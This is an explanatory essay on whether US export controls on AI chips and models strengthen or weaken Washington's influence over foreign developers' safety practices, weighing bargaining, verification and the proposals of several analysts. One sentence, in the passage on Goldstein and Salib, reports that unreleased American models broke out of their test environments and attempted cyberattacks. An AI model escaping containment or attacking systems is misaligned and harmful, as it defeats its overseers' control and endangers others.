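# Does denying access to AI chips and models increase or decrease leverage over other developers' safety practices?

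## What is withheld, from whom, and what leverage over safety means

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Successive administrations have widened, relaxed and rewritten those restrictions, and some American AI companies also refuse to serve Chinese-owned customers. Officials defend the policy on grounds of national security and economic advantage. They say much less about its effect on how much influence the United States and its companies have over the safety practices of developers elsewhere.

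People who work on AI policy disagree about whether denying access increases or decreases leverage over safety practices. Some argue that scarcity creates bargaining power, because a government or company that badly wants chips may accept safety rules to get them. Others reply that a supplier who cuts off a customer loses that customer's dependence and any view of what the customer is doing, and has less standing when countries negotiate common norms.

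*Denial* means withholding chips, computing or models from a foreign developer, whether the law requires it or a company chooses to. *Leverage* is the ability to get another party to do what it otherwise would not, by offering or withholding something it needs. *Safety practices* are what a developer does to find and limit dangerous behaviour or misuse of its models: testing, safeguards, published risk frameworks, incident reporting, and protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft.

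### Chips, rented computing and models

The most familiar restricted product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs very large numbers of calculations in parallel. GPUs supply most of the processing power, or compute, that AI needs. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading ones, and factories in Taiwan make many of them. The US government restricts GPUs through export controls, which are rules that forbid selling a product abroad or require a government licence to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces these rules. A chip made abroad can also need a US licence if the factory used American technology, software or equipment to make it.

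The Bureau also restricts the machines that make chips. A country that can buy the machines can eventually produce its own chips, so a ban on chips alone would become less effective sooner. The U.S. government has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, which both sell such machines, to bring their controls closer to its own.

Remote access means renting chips over the internet from a data centre in another country. For years, American law did not prevent it. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country.

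Finally, the owner of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can withhold the model itself by keeping its weights private and choosing who may use it over the internet. Companies do most of this withholding. Neither a company nor a government can take back an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

### The American rules, 2022 to 2026

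Early controls targeted particular firms. The first Trump administration put Huawei and other Chinese companies on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, and in 2020 it extended licensing to foreign factories that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration introduced controls on China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) summarises the new rules, which covered advanced computing chips, parts for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for advanced chip factories. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories above set technical thresholds faced a "presumption of denial", which in practice comes close to a ban. The rules also restricted Americans from helping such factories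 without a licence.

Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within the limits, slowing the link between them from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the new versions to China as the A800 and H800. The Bureau restricted those chips too in 2023, and Nvidia then released the H20, a further reduced design. In 2024 the Bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes these changes and the many gaps that remained, including Chinese firms that the Bureau never listed.

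In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to regulate the world market for AI chips with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred. A middle group of roughly 120 countries could buy up to a cap. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) puts that cap at the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips per country from 2025 to 2027, or double that if the government signed an agreement with Washington. Data-centre operators could exceed the caps if they met strict security standards and reporting duties, and American operators also had to keep most of their chips in the United States. The rule added the first control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Its aim, according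 to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, was to reserve access for those who would accept "certain safety and security mitigations".

The rule never operated because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, when most of its requirements were to take effect, that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement came after protests from industry and allied governments. The Bureau removed most of the rule's text from the regulations only in November 2026.

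The administration then bargained over individual products. It first required a licence for the H20 and then, in August 2025, approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. A month earlier, it had lifted licence requirements on chip-design software in return for a specific concession from China, which agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms.

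In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for 25 per cent of the money. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The exporter must certify that

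- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them;
- total shipments to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what it ships to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote use;
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips before export.

The laboratory checks the chip's performance. None of these conditions covers how the buyer tests or safeguards the models it trains on the chip. The government collects the 25 per cent charge as an import tariff when the chips arrive in the United States from Taiwan for the laboratory check. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026) lists serious legal doubts about the charge, since one statute forbids fees "in connection with" export licences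 and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It adds that the companies have little reason to sue, because they could lose their licences if they won.

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies while the public is still commenting on it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will serve a data centre that rents significant compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of computing power, or roughly 570 chips at the top of the performance range that the H200 rule allows. Linked data centres count as one.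 Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. The Bureau regards these countries as likely routes for diverting chips to China. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise.

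Across these four years the official reasons have been mostly military and economic. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited weapons, military decision-making and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The H200 rule refers to American technological superiority, and the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing limits. The Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the abandoned rule, is a partial exception. It warned that AI models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, a concern about misuse that safety researchers share. Influence over other developers' safety practices is thus usually a by-product that supporters claim after the fact, so a lack of safety concessions may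 mean only that Washington never asked for any.

### Four conditions for leverage

For denial, or the threat of it, to change how another developer handles safety, four things have to hold together:

1. The other side needs the product.
2. The supplier attaches a safety condition to it.
3. The supplier can credibly give the product and credibly withdraw it.
4. The supplier can see whether the buyer keeps the condition.

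Need for a withheld product weakens with substitution, either by replacing it with a domestic or third-country product or by learning to do with less of it. Two measures help track substitution. The compute gap is the ratio of one country's installed AI computing power to another's, and the capability gap is the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's on the same tests. Denial may itself speed up substitution. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the controls clearly accelerated China's push for self-reliance, although Beijing had adopted that goal in 2014, well before the controls. Need also depends partly on political decisions. After Washington approved the H20, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted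 another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

The terms attached to the H200 include no safety condition. They consist of payments, volume limits and customer screening, and a Chinese laboratory could satisfy all of them without publishing any safety tests. The Diffusion Rule came closer, because it would have made large purchases depend on protections for data centres and weights, and protecting weights is one of the safety practices defined above.

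A buyer has no reason to change its conduct if it expects to be denied, or supplied, whatever it does. The United States has given buyers reasons for both expectations. It published a global framework in January 2025 and dropped it in May. In the same year it restricted the H20 and then licensed it. A bill in Congress, H.R. 6875, would require a joint resolution for each licence to sell certain chips to China, which would make it much harder to promise supply. Leverage also depends on the product. A supplier can stop future shipments of chips but can hardly recall those already installed, whereas a cloud provider or a model company can close an account within a day.

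Checking whether a buyer complies is difficult, since American officials have had trouble tracking even where chips end up. Under the 2022 rules, Chinese companies could be put on the Entity List if their government blocked inspections. But an inspection that confirms a chip's location doesn't show whether its owner tests models for dangerous abilities. A provider that rents out computing or access to a model can observe more of what the customer does, but loses that view when it cuts the customer off. Conditional access, meaning supply that continues only while the buyer follows agreed rules, depends on this kind of observation.

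### A rival, the courted states and allies

How far the four conditions hold depends on who is denied access. China, the rival, has its own chip industry and laboratories that build advanced models, and its government can retaliate. The government has used controls on rare-earth magnets and other materials, and antitrust terms imposed on Nvidia in 2020 that require the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. American policy toward China aims first at slowing it down, so a safety bargain would compete with the purpose of the American controls.

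The Gulf monarchies, India and similar countries buy, or could buy, from both the United States and China. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published an analysis of the debate based on dozens of interviews, some of them in Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. According to the analysis, the Emirati company G42 reportedly shed its Chinese investments and removed Huawei equipment on the way to a partnership with Microsoft, under security protocols that Washington approved. These were real concessions for access to American technology, but they concerned ties to China and the security of equipment, and the analysis does not mention anyone asking how G42 tests its models. Saudi Arabia, facing restrictions on chips, expanded joint ventures with Chinese firms and invested $400 million in the Chinese AI start-up Zhipu. The United States therefore has leverage over these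 states, but China offers them an alternative. Most of them matter more as hosts of data centres than as builders of frontier models, so they could make different concessions on safety, namely rules for facilities, incident reporting and membership of international safety bodies.

Allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands mostly receive what they want, so Washington has little to threaten them with. They also have some leverage of their own. Carnegie warned in 2025 that if the United States restricted allies as well, Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on chipmaking machines, or even roll back their existing controls. Membership of the favoured group of eighteen is disputed. Israel, Poland and Switzerland were left out, and Israel complained.

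### Control, diffusion and leverage as strategies

The December 2024 analysis sorts American opinion into three strategies, which its authors admit are crude groupings.

*Control* keeps the best chips, large computing clusters and frontier weights inside a small club of allies. National security officials tend to favour it, as do analysts who expect dramatic advances in AI within a few years, since on that view even a short lead could be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for it in a widely read memo in June 2024. McGuire told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that controls on chipmaking machines are among the most powerful tools Washington has. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared chip sales to China with selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's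 *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). A safety argument for control is that with fewer competitors at the frontier, each has more room to test its models before release. This is a reason to limit who can build dangerous systems, and it does not require any influence over the practices of those left outside.

*Diffusion* means selling American AI widely and quickly so that the world comes to depend on it. Its supporters have the clearest commercial stake. Chipmakers and equipment makers stand to lose billions in sales under tight controls, while Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have opposed restrictions on model weights. Supporters also argue that a few months' lead in inventing AI matters little if it spreads through economies over decades, as electricity did. They add that customers who are turned away may build on Chinese technology,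 and that exports carry American standards and values abroad. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes a similar defence of the H200 sales, which says they "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

*Leverage*, as a strategy, means trading access for concessions, country by country. Its two groups of supporters want different concessions. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed using export licences to spread AI safety and security rules. Buyers might have to report AI incidents, protect weights against theft, set up AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models) or hold their companies to the commitments of the G7's Hiroshima Process. O'Keefe wanted the conditions limited to catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Traditional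 foreign-policy dealmakers would trade the same access for military basing rights, votes at the United Nations, better trade balances or reduced ties to Huawei. A buyer will concede only so much for chips, so each of these demands leaves less room for demands about safety.

Bargaining of either sort has practical drawbacks. The American government may lose deals and market share to China if it overrates the scarcity of its chips, and it will get too little in return for them if it underrates that scarcity. Negotiations take months, and Chinese officials reportedly pointed to the delays over G42 as evidence that the United States was an unreliable partner. The State and Commerce departments also lack the staff to run dozens of talks at once. Carnegie expected in 2024 that the incoming Trump administration would use chips for economic and diplomatic deals but probably not to spread safety norms,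 and the terms of the H20 and H200 sales have so far matched that expectation.

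## The argument that scarcity buys safety commitments

The argument that denial creates leverage rests on bargaining theory, in which a party signs an agreement when it expects to do better than its best alternative. A supplier who withholds something the other side needs makes that alternative worse, so the other side may accept terms it would once have refused. On this argument, a Chinese government competing in AI without American chips might agree to test models, report incidents or limit training, though it would reject those duties if it could buy all the chips it wanted.

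Supporters usually tell this story from China's side. Washington has a best alternative too, and the same denial improves it.

### A worked example

Suppose each government scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 100. The numbers are illustrative.

| Outcome | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Both race, and China can buy American chips | 60 | 50 |
| Both race, and China cannot buy them | 40 | 70 |
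| A deal: China gets the chips back and accepts safety duties | 55 | 60 |

While China can get chips, it refuses the deal, because the deal is worth 55 to it and refusing is worth 60. Once Washington withholds chips, refusing is worth only 40, so China accepts. Withholding chips therefore affects China's choice the way supporters of scarcity expect.

Washington would have signed while chips were flowing, because the deal was worth 60 to it and the status quo 50. After the denial, it would have to give up a lead worth 70 for the same 60. The denial therefore makes China willing to sign but Washington unwilling, unless the safety gained is worth more than 10 additional points to Washington.

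A smaller deal can avoid this problem. In the table, access to chips gives China 20 points and takes 20 from the United States. The safety duties take 5 points from China (60 against 55) and give the United States 10 (60 against 50). Suppose Washington restores only part of the supply, and the value of chips rises in proportion to the amount. China then needs more than a quarter of the supply to make up for its duties, and Washington loses overall if it restores more than half. Any deal between a quarter and a half leaves both sides better off than the race.

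Substitution can remove that room. If domestic chips raise China's score for racing without American ones from 40 to 58, regaining the withheld chips would add only 2 points. The duties would still subtract 5, so China would refuse even if Washington offered to restore everything. China will never accept duties that lower its score by more than the missing chips would raise it, so in this example leverage runs out once its fallback reaches 55. If the American lead shrinks as China's fallback improves, Washington's score for racing falls to 52. Washington would then gladly sign at 60, but China no longer would.

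Whether scarcity buys safety commitments depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers improve, how much Washington values safety abroad, and whether either side believes the other will keep its promises.

### Why a threat can achieve more than its execution

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that the most successful sanctions are often the ones a government never has to impose. A target that would give in under sanctions does better to give in beforehand and avoid the damage, so the sanctions that governments do impose are mostly aimed at targets that have already decided to hold out. In the American cases he examined, threats won larger concessions than sanctions already in force.

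With chips, substitution adds a second reason. While a ban is only a threat, Chinese developers keep buying American chips, Chinese chipmakers have to compete with better products, and Beijing compares the deal at 55 with a fallback of 40. An actual ban forces those developers to buy at home. Their money pays for better domestic chips, so the fallback starts to rise, and the new factories stay open even if Washington later lifts the ban. An unexecuted threat does less to start this process, although Chinese planners who take it seriously will begin to prepare anyway.

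Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is less encouraging about using either method on a rival. Two governments that expect further conflict worry that a concession today will weaken their position in the next dispute, so the target gives up little even when holding out is expensive. Governments are quickest to sanction these rivals and reluctant to sanction allies, who concede more readily. On this account, American leverage over China is weaker than the size of the chip shortage would suggest.

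A denial already in force can still work as leverage if the target expects it to end in return for compliance. In the worked example, China scores 40 if it races without chips and 35 if it takes on the duties but gets no chips. If Beijing thinks Washington might really restore the full supply, the deal is worth 35 plus 20 times the probability of that, so it beats racing only when the probability is above a quarter. A permanent ban may slow a rival down, but Washington can't offer to lift it in exchange for safety commitments.

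By late 2026 the United States had already carried out much of its threat to deny access. The remaining gaps in the controls were legal purchases of some chips, rented computing abroad, smuggling, and American technology inside Chinese chip factories. Washington could have threatened to close each gap unless China took particular steps on safety. When it moved against rented computing in November 2026, it did not say that better safety practices could get the rule lifted.

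### What Beijing would get for signing

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, makes the most developed case for using denial to reach a safety agreement. McGuire ran US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He calls his approach "maximum pressure", and it has four steps:

1. China puts catching up with the United States ahead of the risks from dangerous models. It trails by about eight months and thinks it can close the gap, so it will not accept limits that would stop it.
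2. The United States closes every gap in its export controls. McGuire expects this to widen the lead to 18 or 24 months, because Chinese firms depend on American compute and, by his estimate, China will make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms.
3. Beijing comes to see American AI as a grave threat to its own security, and so wants an agreement that restrains it, even modestly.
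4. China keeps the agreement because it fears that Washington, with better models, would catch it cheating and retaliate.

He rejects two other ways to change Beijing's mind. Loosening the controls would leave the United States hoping for goodwill, and waiting for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis would mean counting on a disaster.

McGuire wants any dialogue to exclude export controls, so in return for safety commitments China would get restraint on American AI rather than chips. In the worked example, China scores 35 and the United States 80 with the duties in place and no chips restored. The deal could work if American limits raised China's score by more than 5 points and lowered the American score by less than 10. But McGuire explains at length why China would want this deal and says little about why an American administration with a two-year lead would give up part of that lead.

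McGuire's history also gives little support to his method. He notes that Washington and Moscow reached no substantive nuclear agreement until the Cuban Missile Crisis, then signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within nine months of it. He credits the fear that both governments had shared. That is evidence for the effect of a near-disaster, which he doesn't want to wait for, but little evidence for the effect of a widening lead.

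McGuire reports that leading military thinkers in China describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, recounts a meeting in Beijing at which its American writer mentioned the slow growth of US-Soviet nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," a Chinese counterpart answered. Officials who think the weaker side loses by signing may respond to a wider gap by building faster. McGuire thinks a large enough lead would overcome this belief, but he gives no case in which falling further behind made China more willing to accept limits.

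A weaker China might also do something worse than refuse. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. An overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. The worked example leaves out these options, which matter most when China's score for racing is lowest, and maximum pressure aims to make that score as low as possible.

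Like McGuire, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib believe pressure can win an agreement, but they expect different terms. In March 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones, they called for international collaboration in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). By October 2026, unreleased American models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib now argue that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China. It would drop the threat in exchange for a mutual agreement on pacing, meaning slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They assume China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

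If that premise is right, it is a problem for maximum pressure. Suppose the United States first builds a two-year lead and then offers to slow both countries down together. The agreement would preserve the gap, so China would be accepting the second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. Widening the lead makes refusal worse for China, but it also makes the deal worse. If Washington only threatens to widen the lead, the gap stays at around eight months, and Beijing might still find a deal tolerable. Beijing has reason to believe such a threat, since Washington has restricted chips repeatedly since 2022, but it has less reason to believe that the pressure would stop if it signed.

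### Slowing China so that American companies can slow down

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, sees a different role for denial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities because AI has begun to speed up its own development and safety work is falling behind. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

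Bauschard reports that Amodei holds that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects, because China would overtake them if they slowed more. Each month of lead is then a month that American developers can spend on safety without losing first place, and export controls are a way to extend that lead. Amodei asks the US government to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China and to act against smuggling and remote access.

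Denying China access to chips and models would improve safety practices in the United States, because companies there could no longer cite Chinese competition as a reason to hurry. This would not require the agreement of any Chinese official. If anything, the policy assumes that Chinese laboratories will keep taking risks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei restates that he wants to coordinate with China on safety too, "while also holding the line on export controls". That rules out offering China chips in return, so any Chinese concession would have to come from self-interest or in exchange for something else. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He backs three bills in Congress that would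 tighten the controls.

Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes closer to a bargain. It proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. The plan states what a country must do to gain access, which the American controls have mostly not done. The standards include rejecting AI-powered repression, so the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to accept them. A government in the Gulf or South-East Asia might, and for such countries the plan meets more of the conditions for leverage than anything aimed at Beijing.

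How much safety a lead makes possible is disputed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks Amodei's plan relies too heavily on what the United States can do alone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, and even the 24 months that McGuire hopes for would not be enough. Lifland would instead have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing while working to slow China down.

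*America First*, an essay on the same debate, raises the opposite possibility, that denying access could make a deal unnecessary. A deal is needed because of the fear that China might overtake the United States, but if only one country can produce frontier models, that country could slow down by itself.

These disagreements affect whether Washington would sign. In the worked example, the United States refuses to restore all the chips because racing with a lead scores 70 and the deal with every chip restored scores 60. Someone who thinks two years is enough to make advanced AI safe will accept the 70. Someone who agrees with Lifland will think a race is dangerous even for the country in front, and might score it at 55. At that score, Washington would take the deal. The more someone trusts a lead to deliver safety, the less reason they have to trade it for a deal.

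Beijing responded publicly to Amodei within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The state-run newspaper Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, who objected that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while urging restrictions to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These statements show how China responded in public to a plan that combines cooperation with restrictions, but they don't settle what Chinese negotiators would accept in private. Still, the proposal for cooperation was presented to Chinese readers as containment, and the ministry treated one executive's essay as American policy.

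### Promises that either side could break

Washington can trade chips for safety commitments only if Beijing believes it will deliver the chips and keep supplying them. Washington's reversals since 2025 give Beijing little reason to believe this. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes American policy as "inconsistent and mercurial" and finds that even allies and suppliers struggle to plan around it.

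The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills Amodei supports, would further weaken such promises by letting Congress veto sales to China of chips more powerful than the H20, even if the president had approved them. Tom's Hardware reports that it would also terminate existing licences and impose a temporary blanket denial. But the act would make the threat of continued restrictions more believable, because a president could no longer trade them away for soybean purchases or a better summit. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports growing support for tighter controls in both parties. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have to consider whether the next Congress would honour a deal with the current president.

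Some supporters of controls answer that the diplomatic damage is already done. China has lived with the restrictions since 2022, and they argue that lifting them would give up the advantage without restoring trust. Critics reply that a deal requires both leverage and trust, that the United States has plenty of leverage, and that ending a hostile measure restores some trust. The supporters could be right about the lost leverage and the critics about the trust. If the aim is an agreement, the critics' point matters more, because extra pressure cannot make up for a belief that Washington will not keep its promises.

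China may also have reason to break its promises. Suppose it signs the deal in the worked example, gets its chips and ignores its duties. If nobody notices, it scores 60 instead of 55. If Washington finds out and cuts supply, it falls back to 40. China therefore does better by complying only when the chance of being caught is above one in four. That calculation assumes that a new ban would hurt as much as the old one, but chips already installed would keep running. If a renewed ban would push China down only to 50, the chance of being caught must be above one half. If domestic chips hold the fallback at 58, China does better by cheating even if it is certain to be caught.

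Washington could reduce the problem by delivering chips in instalments, so that it always had some left to withhold. China would also want protection, because the United States could stop supplying chips once Chinese laboratories had accepted inspections, and keep what the inspectors had learned. Neither side could take back what it had given, which is a reason to start with small exchanges.

### Checking compliance

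McGuire, who also worked on Russian arms control at the State Department, thinks any agreement with China on AI safety would currently be impossible to verify. He expects American superiority in AI to improve the odds of detecting violations later, but he does not explain what the better models would be used to detect. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to confirm that the others had stopped.

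A limit on total compute is among the easier commitments to verify. Large training runs need many chips in large buildings that draw a lot of electricity, and an inspector can count chips without judging anyone's sincerity. A limit on what the chips do is harder to verify, because someone looking at a data centre from outside cannot tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A duty to test models diligently is harder still, because the result depends on the tester's effort. If a laboratory asks its model only a few superficial questions about biological weapons, it can miss dangerous knowledge that the model has.

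Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant for this last kind of duty. They would work inside a company, much as bank supervisors do, and check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic has committed to the arrangement. It is hard to imagine a Chinese or American laboratory giving that access to the other country's evaluators, so an international version would probably depend on national inspectors whom the other side had some reason to trust.

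American proposals for slowing down at home face a similar choice. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested two methods in September: limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, or blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland favours limits on compute for AI research and warns that decisions to block particular models will be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. A trusted agency might be able to make those decisions within the United States, but between rivals each one would raise suspicion that one side was using safety as an excuse to hold the other back. The rule that Amodei prefers for American companies would therefore be among the hardest to write into a bargain with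 China.

### Whether a government can buy sincerity

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, objects to exchanging chips for safety. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written in July after the two governments had agreed to hold official talks on AI, Sheehan (2026) insists that the talks must not become a place where China offers to do more on safety in return for looser US chip controls. He argues that nobody yet knows how to keep increasingly powerful AI safe, so progress requires a sustained desire to solve the problem, and work done as a "half-hearted concession" to another country will fail. If Chinese officials want to discuss only concessions, he would walk away from the talks.

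Sheehan's alternative is "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks for its own reasons and contact between them would help each do it better. He treats binding agreements as a bonus. The countries could share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. They would favour techniques that add much more safety than capability. A method that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, for instance, would be worth giving even to an adversary. American officials would also learn whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk, which Sheehan considers useful even without trust.

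His objection matters most for how much a deal is worth to Washington. In the worked example, China's safety duties are worth 10 points to the United States and are a 5-point burden to China. If half-hearted work cuts their value to Washington below 5, no quantity of chips can satisfy both sides, because Washington will not give up enough to offset China's burden.

One reply is that some commitments don't depend on enthusiasm. A laboratory can resent a cap on compute and still obey it, and an inspector can check how much compute it uses. The same is partly true of protecting model weights from theft, which Chinese companies have their own reasons to do. It is also partly true of reporting serious incidents, although a reluctant government can decide that an incident was not serious. Sheehan's argument is strongest for research and testing, and a negotiator who accepted it could still bargain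 over limits and leave research to the kind of exchange he describes.

Another reply is that reluctant compliance can change those who comply. A company that hires a testing team to satisfy a foreign supplier then employs people whose careers depend on testing, and they may keep pressing for it. Sheehan's route relies on an existing interest in safety, so it offers little for a laboratory or ministry that has none. None of these proposals includes evidence from AI on how often reluctant compliance becomes real commitment.

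Compute caps are the easiest commitment to check, but a deal that offers chips in exchange for a cap gives China more of what it has promised to limit. Washington could keep China's total below the cap, which would make the chips less valuable to Beijing, or it could offer something else. Under McGuire's deal, the United States would limit American AI, and under Goldstein and Salib's, it would drop the threat. Both would require the United States to accept restrictions on its own developers.

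## The argument that supply carries safety rules with it

Opponents of denial argue that a supplier can set rules for its buyers while it is still selling to them. A foreign data centre full of American chips may come with an export licence, a security contract, an American operator and American software, and any of these can be used to impose rules. A buyer who wants supply to continue has a reason to follow them. If Washington refuses the sale, it loses the chance to set any.

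Selling a chip does not by itself make the buyer test its models or report accidents. Licences, data-centre contracts, cloud accounts, default software and the threat of cutting off supply could each tie the sale to the buyer's conduct. They differ in what they require of the buyer and in who would notice if the buyer stopped complying.

### How rules could travel with a sale

American officials can approve a shipment on condition that the buyer behaves in a certain way. The exporter gathers the buyer's promises and submits them with its application. For H200 sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security limits volume and requires customer screening. Exporters must also list everyone in China and seven other places who will rent the chips remotely, and describe the site's physical security. If the buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass the weights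 of models trained on them to users not listed in the application, unless the Bureau agrees. Read literally, that could stop a customer from publishing an open-weight model trained on the chips, though the rule does not mention open-weight release.

This condition concerns who receives a model, but the Bureau could write a similar one about testing. It might require anyone who trains a model above a certain size on the chips to check whether the model helps with biological weapons and report the result. But an inspector would need access to the model to confirm the result. After delivery, the Bureau's main sanctions against a foreign buyer are to refuse later licences or put the buyer on the Entity List.

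Licence conditions also disappear if the government drops the licence requirement. In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for advanced chips going to the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and two Emirati companies. Earlier licences had limited Chinese customers' remote use of data centres in the UAE. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), those limits lapsed with the licences.

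A data centre contract can control more of the customer's daily operations, because the supplier often runs the building. The customer may have to vet staff, keep records, accept outside audits and ask permission before sharing the equipment. The operator and the auditors check compliance, but the operator earns money from the customer it is supposed to police. Auditors who inspect locks and encryption can judge how easily someone could steal a model, but not whether the model would help an attacker. In an extreme case, the host government could take over the site. The Carnegie Endowment reports that American supporters of tight controls compare this risk to Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956.

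Lennart Heim and Janet Egan proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that compute providers verify customers' identities as banks do. They later pointed out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud providers already measure each customer's compute use for billing and can limit it. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that providers should have legal duties to secure AI systems and keep records, so that governments can enforce rules on AI developers through the providers.

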